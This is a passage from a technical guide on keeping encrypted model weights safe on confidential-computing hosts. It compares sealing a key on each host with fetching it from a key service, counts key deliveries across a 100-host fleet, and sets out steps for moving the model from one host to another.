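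A program can try the key service first and fall back on a sealed copy of the key if it gets no answer. This keeps the model available during an outage, but the owner largely loses the power to refuse a host the key, because a hostile host can block the connection and the program can't distinguish that from an outage. An owner who adds the fallback should regard every host with a sealed copy as having permanent access to the current weights. Keeping the power to refuse means accepting that the program won't start without an answer from the key service.

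Published designs for serving encrypted models mostly have the host fetch the key. Examples are NVIDIA's key-release procedure, described earlier, and the design in the confidential inference paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs. Both make access to the decryption keys depend on attestation. Fetching suits a cloud service, where operators constantly add and remove machines and the model's owner already runs servers. Secret Network has no trusted party to run a key service, so it seals its secret on every node instead.

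For the 800 GB model, fetching the key from a replicated key service is the better default. Sealing makes more sense at a site with an unreliable connection, such as a ship or a factory, and on the key servers themselves.

### A fleet of 100 hosts

Suppose the owner has 100 hosts, each with one sealed copy of the same weight key, and the provider replaces ten of them. The other 90 are unaffected. With sealing, each new host needs the weight key delivered once and then seals its own copy, which makes ten deliveries and ten new sealed copies. With fetching, the new hosts request the key as they would at any start, without sealing anything.

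The difference is larger over a whole year. This example assumes that every host starts 12 times, including once for the update to version 5 and once for a platform patch. After the update and the patch, the provider replaces the ten hosts, which adds ten starts for a total of 1,210. Exact code identity here means that version 5 gets the key from the key service instead of from version 4.

| Design | Existing copies resealed | New sealed copies after a delivery | Keys released by a key service |
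|---|---|---|---|
| Seal to signer identity | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| The same, but each old host sends the key to its replacement | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| Seal to exact code identity | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Fetch from the owner's key service | 0 | 0 | 1,210 |
| Fetch from a key service in TEEs | 0 | 0 | 1,210 |

In the first two rows, each of the 100 hosts reseals once for the program update and once for the platform patch. In the third row, the program can reseal after the patch because its code hasn't changed, but version 5 needs a new key delivery on all 100 hosts. The second row works only if all ten old hosts are still running. If three of them have failed, the key service has to supply the key to their replacements.

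The 1,210 releases are many more than ten, but they average a little over three a day and each carries a 32-byte key, so the workload is no reason to avoid fetching. The 200 reseals also matter, because a wrong mask or version number in any of them could make a sealed copy unreadable.

The number of key releases rises if the owner also introduces new models, each with its own weight key. With signer identity, every new model needs 100 more deliveries and 100 new sealed copies. Four new models a year raise the total from 10 key releases to 410, and twelve raise it to 1,210, the same as fetching the key at every start. Between new models, sealing would still let the hosts restart without the network.

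The designs also differ in what remains on the ten retired hosts. Under the sealing designs, each host leaves with the encrypted weights and a sealed copy of the key that its own processor can still open. Erasing the disks, resetting the platform keys and changing the weight key all have the limits described earlier, and a new weight key would also take 100 deliveries. Under the fetching designs, the old disks contain no copy of the key that the retired processors can open, and the owner only has to remove ten machines from the key service's list.

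For the running example, a planned move from host A to host B can follow this order:

1. The provider copies the encrypted weight file to host B while host A keeps serving.
2. The owner's verifier checks host B's attestation, including its patch level and, for a confidential VM, any migration agent or Migration TD.
3. Version 5 starts on host B, gets the weight key from the key service and loads the model.
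4. If the owner uses sealing, the program seals the key on host B. The owner then restarts the program with the key service blocked, to check that the new copy opens.
5. The provider directs requests to host B, and the program on host A stops.
6. The owner removes host A from the key service's list, and the provider erases the weight file and the sealed copy there.

If step 3 or 4 fails, host A is still serving and still has its sealed copy of the key, so the owner can take as long as necessary to find the cause.
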